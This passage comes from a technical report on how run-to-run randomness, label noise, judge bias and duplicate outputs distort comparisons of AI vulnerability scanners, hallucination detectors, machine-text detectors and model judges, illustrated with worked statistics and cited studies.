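| In at least two of five | 9.9 | 3.3 | 99% | 75% |
| In at least three of five | 9.4 | 0.3 | 94% | 96% |
| In at least four of five | 7.4 | 0.02 | 74% | Over 99% |
| In all five | 3.3 | Almost none | 33% | Nearly 100% |

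The union of the five runs includes nearly all the bugs, but a reviewer has to read about 26 findings, compared with 12 from a single run. Keeping only findings that appear in at least three of the five runs gives higher precision and recall than a single run. Keeping only those that appear in all five discards two-thirds of the real bugs, because even a bug with an 80% chance of being found in each run is usually missed at least once.

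The best threshold depends on the consequences of mistakes. If a program can easily test each finding by trying to exploit it, taking the union of findings from all scans makes sense, but if an engineer has to spend a day on each one, a threshold of two or three scans may be better.

Thresholds also make the identity rule more important. Suppose the scanner reports each real bug with the same 80% chance, but half the time it gives the line where the input arrives and half the time the line where the damage happens. If the rule treats those as different findings, each has a 40% chance of appearing in a given run. Requiring a finding to appear in three of five runs then keeps about 63% of the real bugs, compared with 94% if the rule merges the two locations, even though the scanner detects the bugs equally often in both cases.

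### Do real findings recur more often?

The threshold works well in this example because real bugs are eight times as likely as spurious ones to appear in a given run. Scanners may not show this gap, since a model can make the same mistake in every run.

Suppose that the average run still contains four spurious findings, but two of them recur in every run. The other two come from 20 harmless places, each with a 10% chance of being flagged. A single run still has 67% precision, but keeping only findings that appear in at least three of five runs now gives 81% precision instead of 96%. With more runs and the same majority rule, precision can't rise much above 83%, because the two recurring mistakes always pass the majority rule along with the ten real bugs.

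The Snyk study contains an example of such a mistake. One application has a function that looks like a database query but only prints its input and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. The models reported an SQL injection there in all 25 runs. In another application, they reported in all 25 runs an SQL injection that Snyk Code had missed, and Tal and colleagues think this one is probably real. No recurrence threshold would separate the two findings, because both appeared in every run.

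In the study's overall figures, 85% of the matched findings appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the unmatched ones. This gap still appears to favour thresholds, but some of it comes from the scoring, which used different rules for the two groups to decide whether findings were the same. A model matched a reference finding if it reported the same type of flaw, regardless of the location it gave. Unmatched findings counted as the same only if the type, file and line all agreed. If a model moved a report by one line between runs, a matched finding would still count as recurring, while an unmatched one would count as two findings that each appeared less often.

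The reference set is also biased towards flaws that recur across scans. It contains only flaws that a conventional rule-based scanner can find in small applications, and the models were best at finding familiar types such as SQL injection and hardcoded passwords. The study is decent evidence that models repeatedly find well-known kinds of bug, but it provides little evidence about subtler ones.

Subtler bugs seem to recur much less. In *Mjolnir*, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026) scanned firmware that checks a computer's other software before letting it start. Many flaws in such code depend on the project's own security rules, such as which callers it should trust. The project's maintainers labelled findings from several models without knowing which tool produced them, and judged all 24 from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to be real. Across five runs of that model, 16 of 25 distinct issues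 appeared in only one run. If precision was similarly high in all five runs, even requiring an issue to appear in two runs would have discarded mostly real bugs.

The Pillow scans support the same conclusion, though with very few cases. The old version contained 21 vulnerabilities that the developers later disclosed and fixed, but only five of them reached the language model. The ten runs reported four of these five at least once, but a typical run reported only one. The four therefore appeared in roughly a quarter of the runs on average, while the average finding appeared in 55%. The known real bugs recurred less often than the scanner's other findings, many of which may be false.

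More runs wouldn't have found the other 16 vulnerabilities. For 14 of them, no rule flagged the right place in the code, and a filter removed the other two before the model saw them. Wu and colleagues also used how often findings recurred to estimate how many new ones further runs would add. Their method, Chao2, comes from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they have missed from the number that turned up in only one or two samples. It gave a total of about 302 findings, compared with the 243 they had seen. This total is an estimate of how many places this scanner would ever report, not of how many vulnerabilities Pillow has.

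On this evidence, it is reasonable to check recurring findings first, but a finding shouldn't be deleted just because it doesn't recur. A successful exploit is much stronger evidence than recurrence that a finding is real. A failed exploit attempt is less conclusive, because the test may not have reached the flaw. MacDonald and colleagues keep such findings open as unverified unless the attempt shows that nobody could exploit them.

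The spurious findings in the example also varied independently of each other, but those in real scans may not. When the Pillow scanner gave the model several places to judge together, the model's verdicts on them tended to change together. The 509 places with conflicting verdicts came from 153 of 1,345 batches. This correlation doesn't alter the averages in the table, but it makes results vary more from one set of five runs to another, because several findings can appear or disappear at once.

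### Equal budgets

Two copies of the scanner in the example can appear to differ if one gets more runs. An evaluator who compares the union of five runs of the first copy with one run of the second will report 100% recall for the first and 80% for the second. If the evaluator keeps only findings that appear in at least three of the five runs, the first copy has both higher recall and higher precision. As with reporting only the best run, the advantage comes from the extra attempts.

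A fair comparison gives both scanners the same budget and lets each use it as its developers recommend. The simplest budget is an equal number of runs, but a run can cost much more with one model than with another. On the 8,115 places in Pillow, one run cost about $161 with OpenAI's small gpt-5-mini and about $900 with its larger GPT-5.5. Five gpt-5-mini runs therefore cost about $805, less than one GPT-5.5 run, and they produced about 208 distinct findings on average, compared with 127 from the single GPT-5.5 run.

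Wu and colleagues conclude that several runs of the small model give better coverage for the money. The runs do produce more findings for the money, but nobody checked how many of the additional ones were real. In the example, taking the union of five runs instead of a single run adds two real bugs and about 12 spurious findings, so a longer list can easily be worse. Reviewing 208 findings also takes more of an engineer's time than reviewing 127, and that time may cost more than the scan. An equal-budget comparison should therefore include the cost of review or limit how many findings each scanner may submit.

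Repeating only one model's scans also makes it hard to tell which differences come from the models. One run of gpt-5-mini contained 78% of GPT-5.5's findings, but two runs of gpt-5-mini overlapped by about as much (79%), so the findings it missed may reflect random variation rather than a limit of the smaller model. Ten runs of gpt-5-mini contained nearly everything GPT-5.5 had reported.

An evaluator with ten runs of one scanner and three of another can still use all the data. As with pass@k, averaging over every group of three among the ten runs shows what three runs would typically find. Wu and colleagues calculated coverage this way and found that three runs contained 76% of the ten-run total on average, and five contained 86%.

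A team that can afford two scans may do better with two different models than with two runs of the same one. In the Snyk study, Claude Opus 4.6 at its medium setting matched the same 25 reference findings in all five runs, so the last four added none. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed 265 distinct root causes across all their configurations, but the best configuration found only 60% of them in two runs. About one in seven of the 265 came from a single model. An evaluator can test whether two models do better by comparing the pair with two runs of each model alone.

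Some comparisons remain valid even when the scanners have unequal budgets. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) set no common limit on spending. On real projects, a specialised scanner called RepoAudit cost an average of $172.77 per project with its original model, while OpenAI's general coding agent Codex cost $5.38. In a separate test on 110 known bugs in C and C++ programs, Codex found 66 and RepoAudit found none. Since the cheaper tool won by so much, extra spending can't explain its lead. Unequal budgets matter most when the scanner with more runs or more money wins, because the evaluator then can't tell whether it is better or just had more chances.

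## How does randomness distort comparisons of hallucination detectors, text detectors and model judges?

A vulnerability scanner searches code that stays the same between runs, but most other detectors judge text that a model would have written differently on another run. A comparison of such detectors can therefore contain three sources of randomness: the text, the label that records whether the text really is a hallucination (or harmful, or machine-written), and any random sampling inside the detector.

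Suppose a model answers 200 questions, a judge model marks each answer right or wrong, and two detectors try to predict the marks. An evaluator can measure each source of chance by repeating one step:

| Source of chance | What to repeat | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's own sampling | The detector's run | The answers and their labels |
| The labels | The judge's marking | The answers and the detectors' scores |
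| The generated text | The model's answers | The questions, the models and all settings |

New answers need new labels and new detector scores, so the spread in the last row includes variation from all three. Rerunning only the detector takes little compute, but it can make a comparison look much steadier than it is.

### What AUROC measures

Most detectors give each answer a score, and the user picks a cut-off above which an answer counts as a hallucination. A lower cut-off catches more hallucinations but also flags more correct answers. The ROC curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of correct answers flagged, at every cut-off, and AUROC is the area under that curve. Equivalently, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026, *PARALLAX*).

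For example, suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A tie counts as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower figure means the detector tends to score correct answers higher than hallucinated ones.

AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off or on how common hallucinations are, so it is convenient for comparing results across datasets. But a user has to choose one cut-off, and usually wants few false alarms. AUROC gives equal weight to every pair of one hallucinated and one correct answer, including pairs that matter only if the user is willing to flag half of all correct answers.

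The two measures can therefore rank detectors differently. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested detectors on videos that a model had generated from the first frame of real footage. DeCoF had an AUROC of 0.625 and ForgeLens had 0.600. But with cut-offs that wrongly flagged 5% of real videos, ForgeLens caught 19.0% of the fakes and DeCoF caught 3.9%, less than the 5% that guessing would catch.

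For example, a detector that scores 20% of fakes above every real video but can't tell the other fakes from real videos would have an AUROC of only 0.60, yet it would catch 24% of fakes at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector that is slightly better than guessing in the middle of the score range but poor at the top can have a higher AUROC and be nearly useless at that false-alarm rate.

Results at a fixed false-alarm rate are usually noisier, though. With 100 correct answers, the cut-off for a 5% false-alarm rate is at about the fifth-highest score, so one or two unusual answers can move the cut-off a long way.

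### Detectors that sample several answers

Many hallucination detectors ask the model the same question several times. A model that knows the answer should repeat it, while one that is making something up will often say something different each time. SelfCheckGPT checks whether the extra answers support or contradict the original. Semantic entropy groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

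semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all groups. If six of ten answers mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Nice, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten mean Paris, the entropy is zero, whether or not Paris is the correct answer.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) found that this happens often. They compared 13 detectors on seven datasets, usually with ten sampled answers per query. All the samples fell into one group for 39% of hallucinated queries on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and for 99% on summaries of invented financial documents. On the summaries, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.504 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.51). The interval is narrow because nearly every query gets the same score.

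The number of samples affects how often the detector misses disagreement that exists. Suppose a model has one favourite wrong answer and otherwise gives a different answer each time. The chance that all the samples agree is:

| How often the model gives its favourite answer | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

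With three samples, the detector gives the hallucination in the top row a score of zero about half the time and a much higher score the other half. Ten samples mostly solve this problem, but no number of samples helps in the bottom row.

When Pawar and colleagues varied the number of samples from 3 to 20, ten samples gave the highest average AUROC across six text datasets, but the best number differed between datasets and adding samples didn't consistently help. Raising the temperature also had opposite effects on different datasets. For one family of detectors, which learns from both semantic entropy and token probabilities, raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 lowered AUROC from 0.700 to 0.461 on AmbigQA but increased it from 0.634 to 0.706 on HotpotQA. With about 200 queries in each dataset, chance could explain the HotpotQA gain but probably not the much larger fall on AmbigQA.

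An evaluator can remove some of this noise by giving every detector the same samples. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 detection methods, using five sampled answers per input. An unusual set of samples then affects all the detectors that use them, so its effect partly cancels out when those detectors are compared. But the study used one random seed, so it can't show whether another five samples per input would rank the detectors in the same order.

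The ranking of the detectors also changed with the task. For Llama 3.1 8B's answers to maths questions, one version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.81 and semantic entropy had 0.51. On programming tasks, semantic entropy had the higher AUROC, at 0.67 compared with 0.55.

*OpenHalDet* reports more than 500 AUROC values in its main results table, many of them close to 0.5 but none below it. Detectors that are no better than guessing should fall below 0.5 about half the time. One possible explanation is that the researchers chose the direction of some scores after seeing which direction worked. If a useless detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.05, always choosing the better direction raises its average from 0.50 to about 0.54.

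### Ghost and flickering hallucinations

Some models repeat their mistakes far more than others, which can distort a comparison even when the detector hasn't changed. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) tested four models on factual questions, asking each question three times. It counted a question as hallucinated if none of the three responses contained the correct answer. It called the hallucination a "ghost" if more than half of the responses agreed with each other, and "flickering" otherwise.

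For example, one model said three times that the footballer Masahito Noto plays baseball, which is a ghost. Asked who composed *The Mission*, it answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors", which is flickering. (The composer was Ennio Morricone.)

A detector that measures disagreement between the answers had an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 on ghosts and 0.80 to 0.96 on flickering hallucinations. Darshan and colleagues point out that this result is partly circular, because agreement between answers both defines the two kinds of hallucination and determines the detector's score. When they kept the same groups but scored the full replies by shared words or similarity of meaning, the gap in AUROC shrank to between 0.08 and 0.29. Detection was still better on flickering hallucinations for every model and dataset.

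That test still used the same replies to sort the hallucinations and to score them. In a stricter test, the researchers had a model called LLaDA answer each of 150 questions 18 times, then sorted the hallucinations using nine of the answers and scored them using the other nine. The average gap measured by shared words was 0.31 on TriviaQA, 0.14 on HotpotQA and 0.07 on PopQA. The gap on PopQA nearly vanished when measured by meaning. Ghosts therefore do seem harder to detect, but how much harder depends on the dataset.

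The labels "ghost" and "flickering" are themselves noisy. Labels based on three answers matched those based on 18 for only about 79% of hallucinated questions. The number of answers also affects what counts as a hallucination. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that all its answers are wrong is 73% with three answers but only 15% with 18.

Each pair in the AUROC calculation contains one hallucination, which is either a ghost or flickering, so the overall figure is a weighted average:

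overall AUROC = (share of ghosts × AUROC on ghosts) + (share of flickering × AUROC on flickering)

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.55 on ghosts and 0.90 on flickering hallucinations. Its overall AUROC is 0.655 if 70% of a model's hallucinations are ghosts, but 0.795 if only 30% are, even though its AUROC on each kind stays the same.

The same effect can reverse the ranking of two detectors, depending on which hallucinations the evaluator collected. Suppose another detector has an AUROC of 0.70 on ghosts and 0.75 on flickering hallucinations. When 70% of the hallucinations are ghosts, it scores higher than the first detector (0.715 to 0.655). When 30% are ghosts, it scores lower (0.735 to 0.795).

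The study's own data contain a striking case. On HotpotQA, the disagreement detector gave these results for LLaDA and another model, Dream:

| Model | Share of ghosts | AUROC on ghosts | AUROC on flickering | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 70% | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Dream | 28.5% | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

For Dream, the detector did worse on both kinds of hallucination but better overall. Dream answered only 200 questions, and its overall lead is little more than one standard error, so a rerun might not reproduce it. The difference in the share of ghosts is much larger. Across the three datasets, ghosts made up 16% to 30% of Dream's hallucinations and 59% to 77% of the other models'.

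This difference remains when the models are compared on the same questions. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 questions, of which 181 were ghosts for LLaDA but flickering for Dream, and only 17 were the reverse. However, the shares depend on the rule for deciding whether two answers agree. When Darshan and colleagues required each answer to logically imply the other, LLaDA's share of ghosts on TriviaQA fell from 77% to 44%. Evaluators who publish separate results for each kind should therefore also publish the rule.

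### Two leaders on the same 30 queries

How an evaluator calculates AUROC can also decide which detector leads. One of Pawar and colleagues' datasets has 30 queries about long regulatory and financial documents, each containing five questions. Some of their detectors need training, so they divided the queries into five groups, trained on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been scored. They then calculated AUROC in two ways, by averaging the five groups' AUROCs and by pooling all 30 scores first:

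| Detector | Average of five groups | All 30 pooled | 95% interval when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated Hybrid | 0.731 | 0.688 | 0.47 to 0.88 |
| CoCoA SP | 0.683 | 0.728 | 0.53 to 0.92 |

Gated Hybrid uses a form of semantic entropy when the samples fall into several groups by meaning, and a trained classifier when they all fall into one group. CoCoA SP needs no training and multiplies the model's uncertainty about its answer by how much that answer differs in meaning from the samples.

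The two calculations compare different pairs of hallucinated and correct queries. Each group has only six queries, about three of each kind, which makes about nine pairs per group and 45 across the five groups. The pooled figures are consistent with a split of 14 and 16, which makes 224 pairs, most of them between queries in different groups. Each group's Gated Hybrid scores come from a separately trained classifier, so they may not be on the same scale, which could hurt its pooled result. CoCoA SP uses the same formula throughout, so its rise from 0.683 to 0.728 comes only from the choice of pairs.

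CoCoA SP's pooled lead is about nine pairs out of 224, and the intervals are very wide. Pawar and colleagues don't claim a winner on this dataset or any of their others.

They also report results for newly generated answers from the same model, GPT-4.1-mini. On the 30 queries, CoCoA SP tied for first at 0.771 with a detector that had scored 0.607 the first time. On the financial summaries, the AUROC of the TopK detector fell from 0.61 to 0.31. That is so far below the original interval (0.51 to 0.70) that the labels or settings may have changed as well as the text.

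### When the labels are wrong

Random labelling mistakes make good detectors look worse. Suppose 10% of the answers labelled as hallucinations are really correct, and 5% of those labelled correct are really hallucinations. If the mistakes have nothing to do with the detectors' scores, then:

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 0.10 − 0.05) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

A true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.755, and 0.70 becomes 0.67. The better detector still leads on average, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.085, so an evaluator needs about 40% more items to detect that lead with the same confidence.

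A judge's mistakes can change how detectors rank if those mistakes depend on the answer. If a judge tends to accept anything that sounds confident, it will label many confident hallucinations as correct. A detector that also rates confident answers as reliable will then seem more accurate than it is, and regrading the answers with the same judge won't reveal the problem. Changing the judge's prompt can also reverse a ranking, as the study of uncertainty methods in the opening section suggested.

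The rule for combining verdicts also affects the error rate. Pawar and colleagues judged each financial summary twice and counted it as hallucinated if either verdict flagged it. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging an accurate summary, this rule wrongly flags nearly 10% of accurate summaries, though it also catches more real hallucinations.

A detector can score well on some datasets by picking up differences in wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of six popular datasets put the answers to be judged in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a crude method that compares the wording of answers without looking at the model reached an AUROC of 0.98. A detector that relies on wording would still score high on such data however many times the test was rerun.

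On the two datasets where models wrote their answers freely, the crude method did no better than guessing. On one of them, RAGTruth, all 22 detection methods had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57, and none was significantly better than chance. The researchers held out 100 of the dataset's 500 answers for testing. With a test set of that size and the same share of hallucinated answers, a useless detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a ranking of the 22 methods would mostly reflect luck.

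### When repeated verdicts help

Model judges vary widely in how consistently they grade the same reply. In Larsen's study of refusals, the judge gave mixed labels to about 6% of the sets of five identical replies. If each mixed set contained only two different labels, two gradings of the same reply would disagree between 2% and 4% of the time. The judge that graded the small Tamil model was much less consistent. At least 11 of its 100 verdicts must have changed between two gradings, and probably more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

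Averaging repeated verdicts reduces random error but leaves bias untouched. If a judge's scores have a constant bias and independent random noise, the typical error of an average of *k* verdicts is:

typical error = √(bias² + noise² / *k*)

For a judge that scores answers out of ten, with random noise of 0.8 points, this gives:

| Judge's bias | 1 verdict | 5 verdicts | 20 verdicts | Unlimited verdicts |
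|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 points | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Using five verdicts removes more than half of the unbiased judge's error but only about a third of the biased judge's. Going from five verdicts to 20 barely reduces the biased judge's error.

A judge's bias doesn't change the ranking if it raises every answer's score by the same half a point. But if the judge adds that half point only to long answers, it will favour whichever model writes more, and repeating the verdicts won't correct this.

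To reduce a bias, the evaluator has to change whatever causes it. If a judge tends to choose the answer shown first, the evaluator can largely cancel that bias by collecting one verdict in each order, but not by collecting ten in the same order. If the judge tends to choose longer answers, the evaluator could compare its verdicts with people's on a sample of long and short answers, or use several different judges.

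Majority votes have the same limitation, because they reinforce any mistake that the judge makes more than half the time.

Extra verdicts on the same answer also don't reduce the noise from randomness in the answer. If answers are easy to generate, an evaluator who can collect five verdicts per question should usually collect one on each of five different answers, because averaging them reduces the noise from both the judge and the answers.

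### Decoding settings and machine-written text

The settings used to generate text can change how easily detectors identify it as machine-written. Many of these detectors measure how predictable a passage is to a language model, since model output tends to contain more probable words than human writing. The surprise of a token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so likely tokens have low surprise.

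The sunset question from the opening section, where a model gives "west" 60%, "east" 30% and "north" 10%, shows how settings affect this measure. A repetition penalty makes a model less likely to choose tokens it has already used. Suppose "west" has already appeared and the penalty cuts its weight to a third. If the detector measures surprise with the original probabilities, the averages are:

| Setting | West | East | North | Average surprise |
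|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.51 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Nucleus sampling that excludes "north" | 67% | 33% | 0% | 0.74 |
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.90 |
| Temperature 2 | 47% | 33% | 19% | 1.09 |
| Temperature 1 with a repetition penalty | 33% | 50% | 17% | 1.16 |

Suppose a detector flags any passage with an average surprise below 1.0. If every token behaved like this one, the detector would catch nearly all long passages written with the first four settings and miss nearly all of those written with the last two. A second detector that uses vocabulary instead, and catches 80% of passages at every setting, would do worse than the first on greedy text and better on text written with the penalty.

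Rerunning the generator with new seeds would not reveal this. At temperature 1, the surprise of a single token in the example has a standard deviation of 0.56. The average over 500 independent tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.025, while lowering the temperature to 0.5 shifts that average by 0.21. Short passages vary more. Over 20 tokens, the standard deviation of the average is 0.13, so chance can easily push a passage across the cut-off.

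Decoding settings also affect the detection of real text, which is more complicated than one repeated choice. RAID, a large benchmark that Dugan, Hwang and colleagues published in 2024, included text from greedy decoding and from sampling, with and without a repetition penalty. Detection rates varied a great deal between these settings, and the penalty generally made text harder to detect. RAID's generators included GPT-2 and Llama 2, so its figures are a poor guide to current models.

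An evaluator should therefore generate text at the settings people are likely to use and publish results for each setting, because an average depends on the mix of settings. Similarly, a hallucination detector's AUROC depends on the mix of ghosts and flickering hallucinations.

### Duplicate generations

A model that answers 200 questions ten times each produces 2,000 answers, many of which may be nearly identical. Treating them as independent is the same pooling mistake as with repeated runs. If the ten answers to each question are identical, the confidence interval will be about a third as wide as it should be. Darshan et al. and Pawar et al. both avoided this by resampling whole prompts in the bootstrap.

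Duplicate answers can also end up in both the training and test data. Suppose a detector only learns to recognise answers it has seen before, and 60% of the test answers have copies in the training data. It gets those right and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is 80% if half of all answers are hallucinated. Its accuracy on new questions would be 50%, but it would rank above a detector that is right 70% of the time on both the test and new questions.

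Splitting the data by prompt prevents this, because all the answers to a prompt go to the same side. Prompts that are close paraphrases should also stay together. Removing exact copies of answers is not enough, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer in different words. On the 181 questions where LLaDA produced ghosts and Dream's answers flickered, LLaDA repeated its wrong answer word for word on 34% and in different words on 63%.

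Removing duplicates also changes the share of each kind of output. Suppose a model replies to a harmful request ten times, with eight identical refusals and two different harmful answers. Harmful replies make up 20% of the ten, but 67% of the three left after duplicates are removed. Only the 20% estimates how often a user would get a harmful reply, because the 67% counts each distinct reply once, however often the model gave it.

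In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of harmful text. For one of their two datasets, they kept one training response per prompt, choosing a harmful one where possible, then a refusal, then any other safe response. They then balanced the three groups, so a third of the training responses were harmful. They left the test data unfiltered, and for the model Qwen3 8B about 16% of the test responses were harmful.

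Keeping one response per prompt, and choosing a harmful one wherever possible, is a sensible way to build training data for a detector because it provides plenty of harmful examples without repeating prompts. But it makes the dataset unsuitable for estimating how often a model's responses are harmful. If every response had a 10% chance of being harmful and each prompt had ten responses, 65% of the dataset would be harmful.

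Detectors that measure disagreement only work properly if duplicate answers are kept. In the earlier example, six answers meant Paris, three meant Lyon and one meant Nice. Keeping only one answer for each city would raise the semantic entropy from 0.90 to 1.10. A model that answered Paris 98 times out of 100, and Lyon and Nice once each, would get the same score.

### Video detectors that barely changed

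Regenerating the test outputs doesn't always change the results much. Liang and colleagues used four open video generators to make 1,830 clips each, then repeated this with two more seeds, keeping the prompts and starting images fixed. For each generator, the average AUROC of seven detectors varied by at most 1.05 percentage points across the three seeds. The share of fakes caught by language models trained to recognise generated video varied by at most 2.5 points.

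The large number of clips explains much of this stability. If a detector catches about a third of fakes and its results on different clips are independent, the standard deviation of its catch rate is 1.1 points with 1,830 clips. The highest and lowest catch rates from three seeds would typically differ by about two points, close to the largest changes Liang and colleagues saw. With 30 clips, the standard deviation would be nearly nine points and the typical difference about 15 points.

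The seven detectors also performed close to chance, with average AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, and a detector at chance level stays near 0.5 whatever the seed. Averaging the seven smooths the results further. Individual detectors varied more, but their overall pattern across the four generators stayed very similar.

Changing how the videos were made had a much larger effect than changing the seed. When one generator worked from text alone, DeCoF's AUROC was 0.67 and ForgeLens's was 0.24. When it started from the first frame of a real video, the AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.60.

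Changing the seed also did not reveal a flaw in Skyra, one of the language-model detectors. Skyra normally receives the time of each frame along with the image, and one version's detection rate for fakes was 48.6 points higher on clips that ended at exactly five seconds than on other clips. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers and left the images unchanged, the difference fell to 1.5 points, and average accuracy, with real and fake videos weighted equally, fell from 68.5% to 54.4%.
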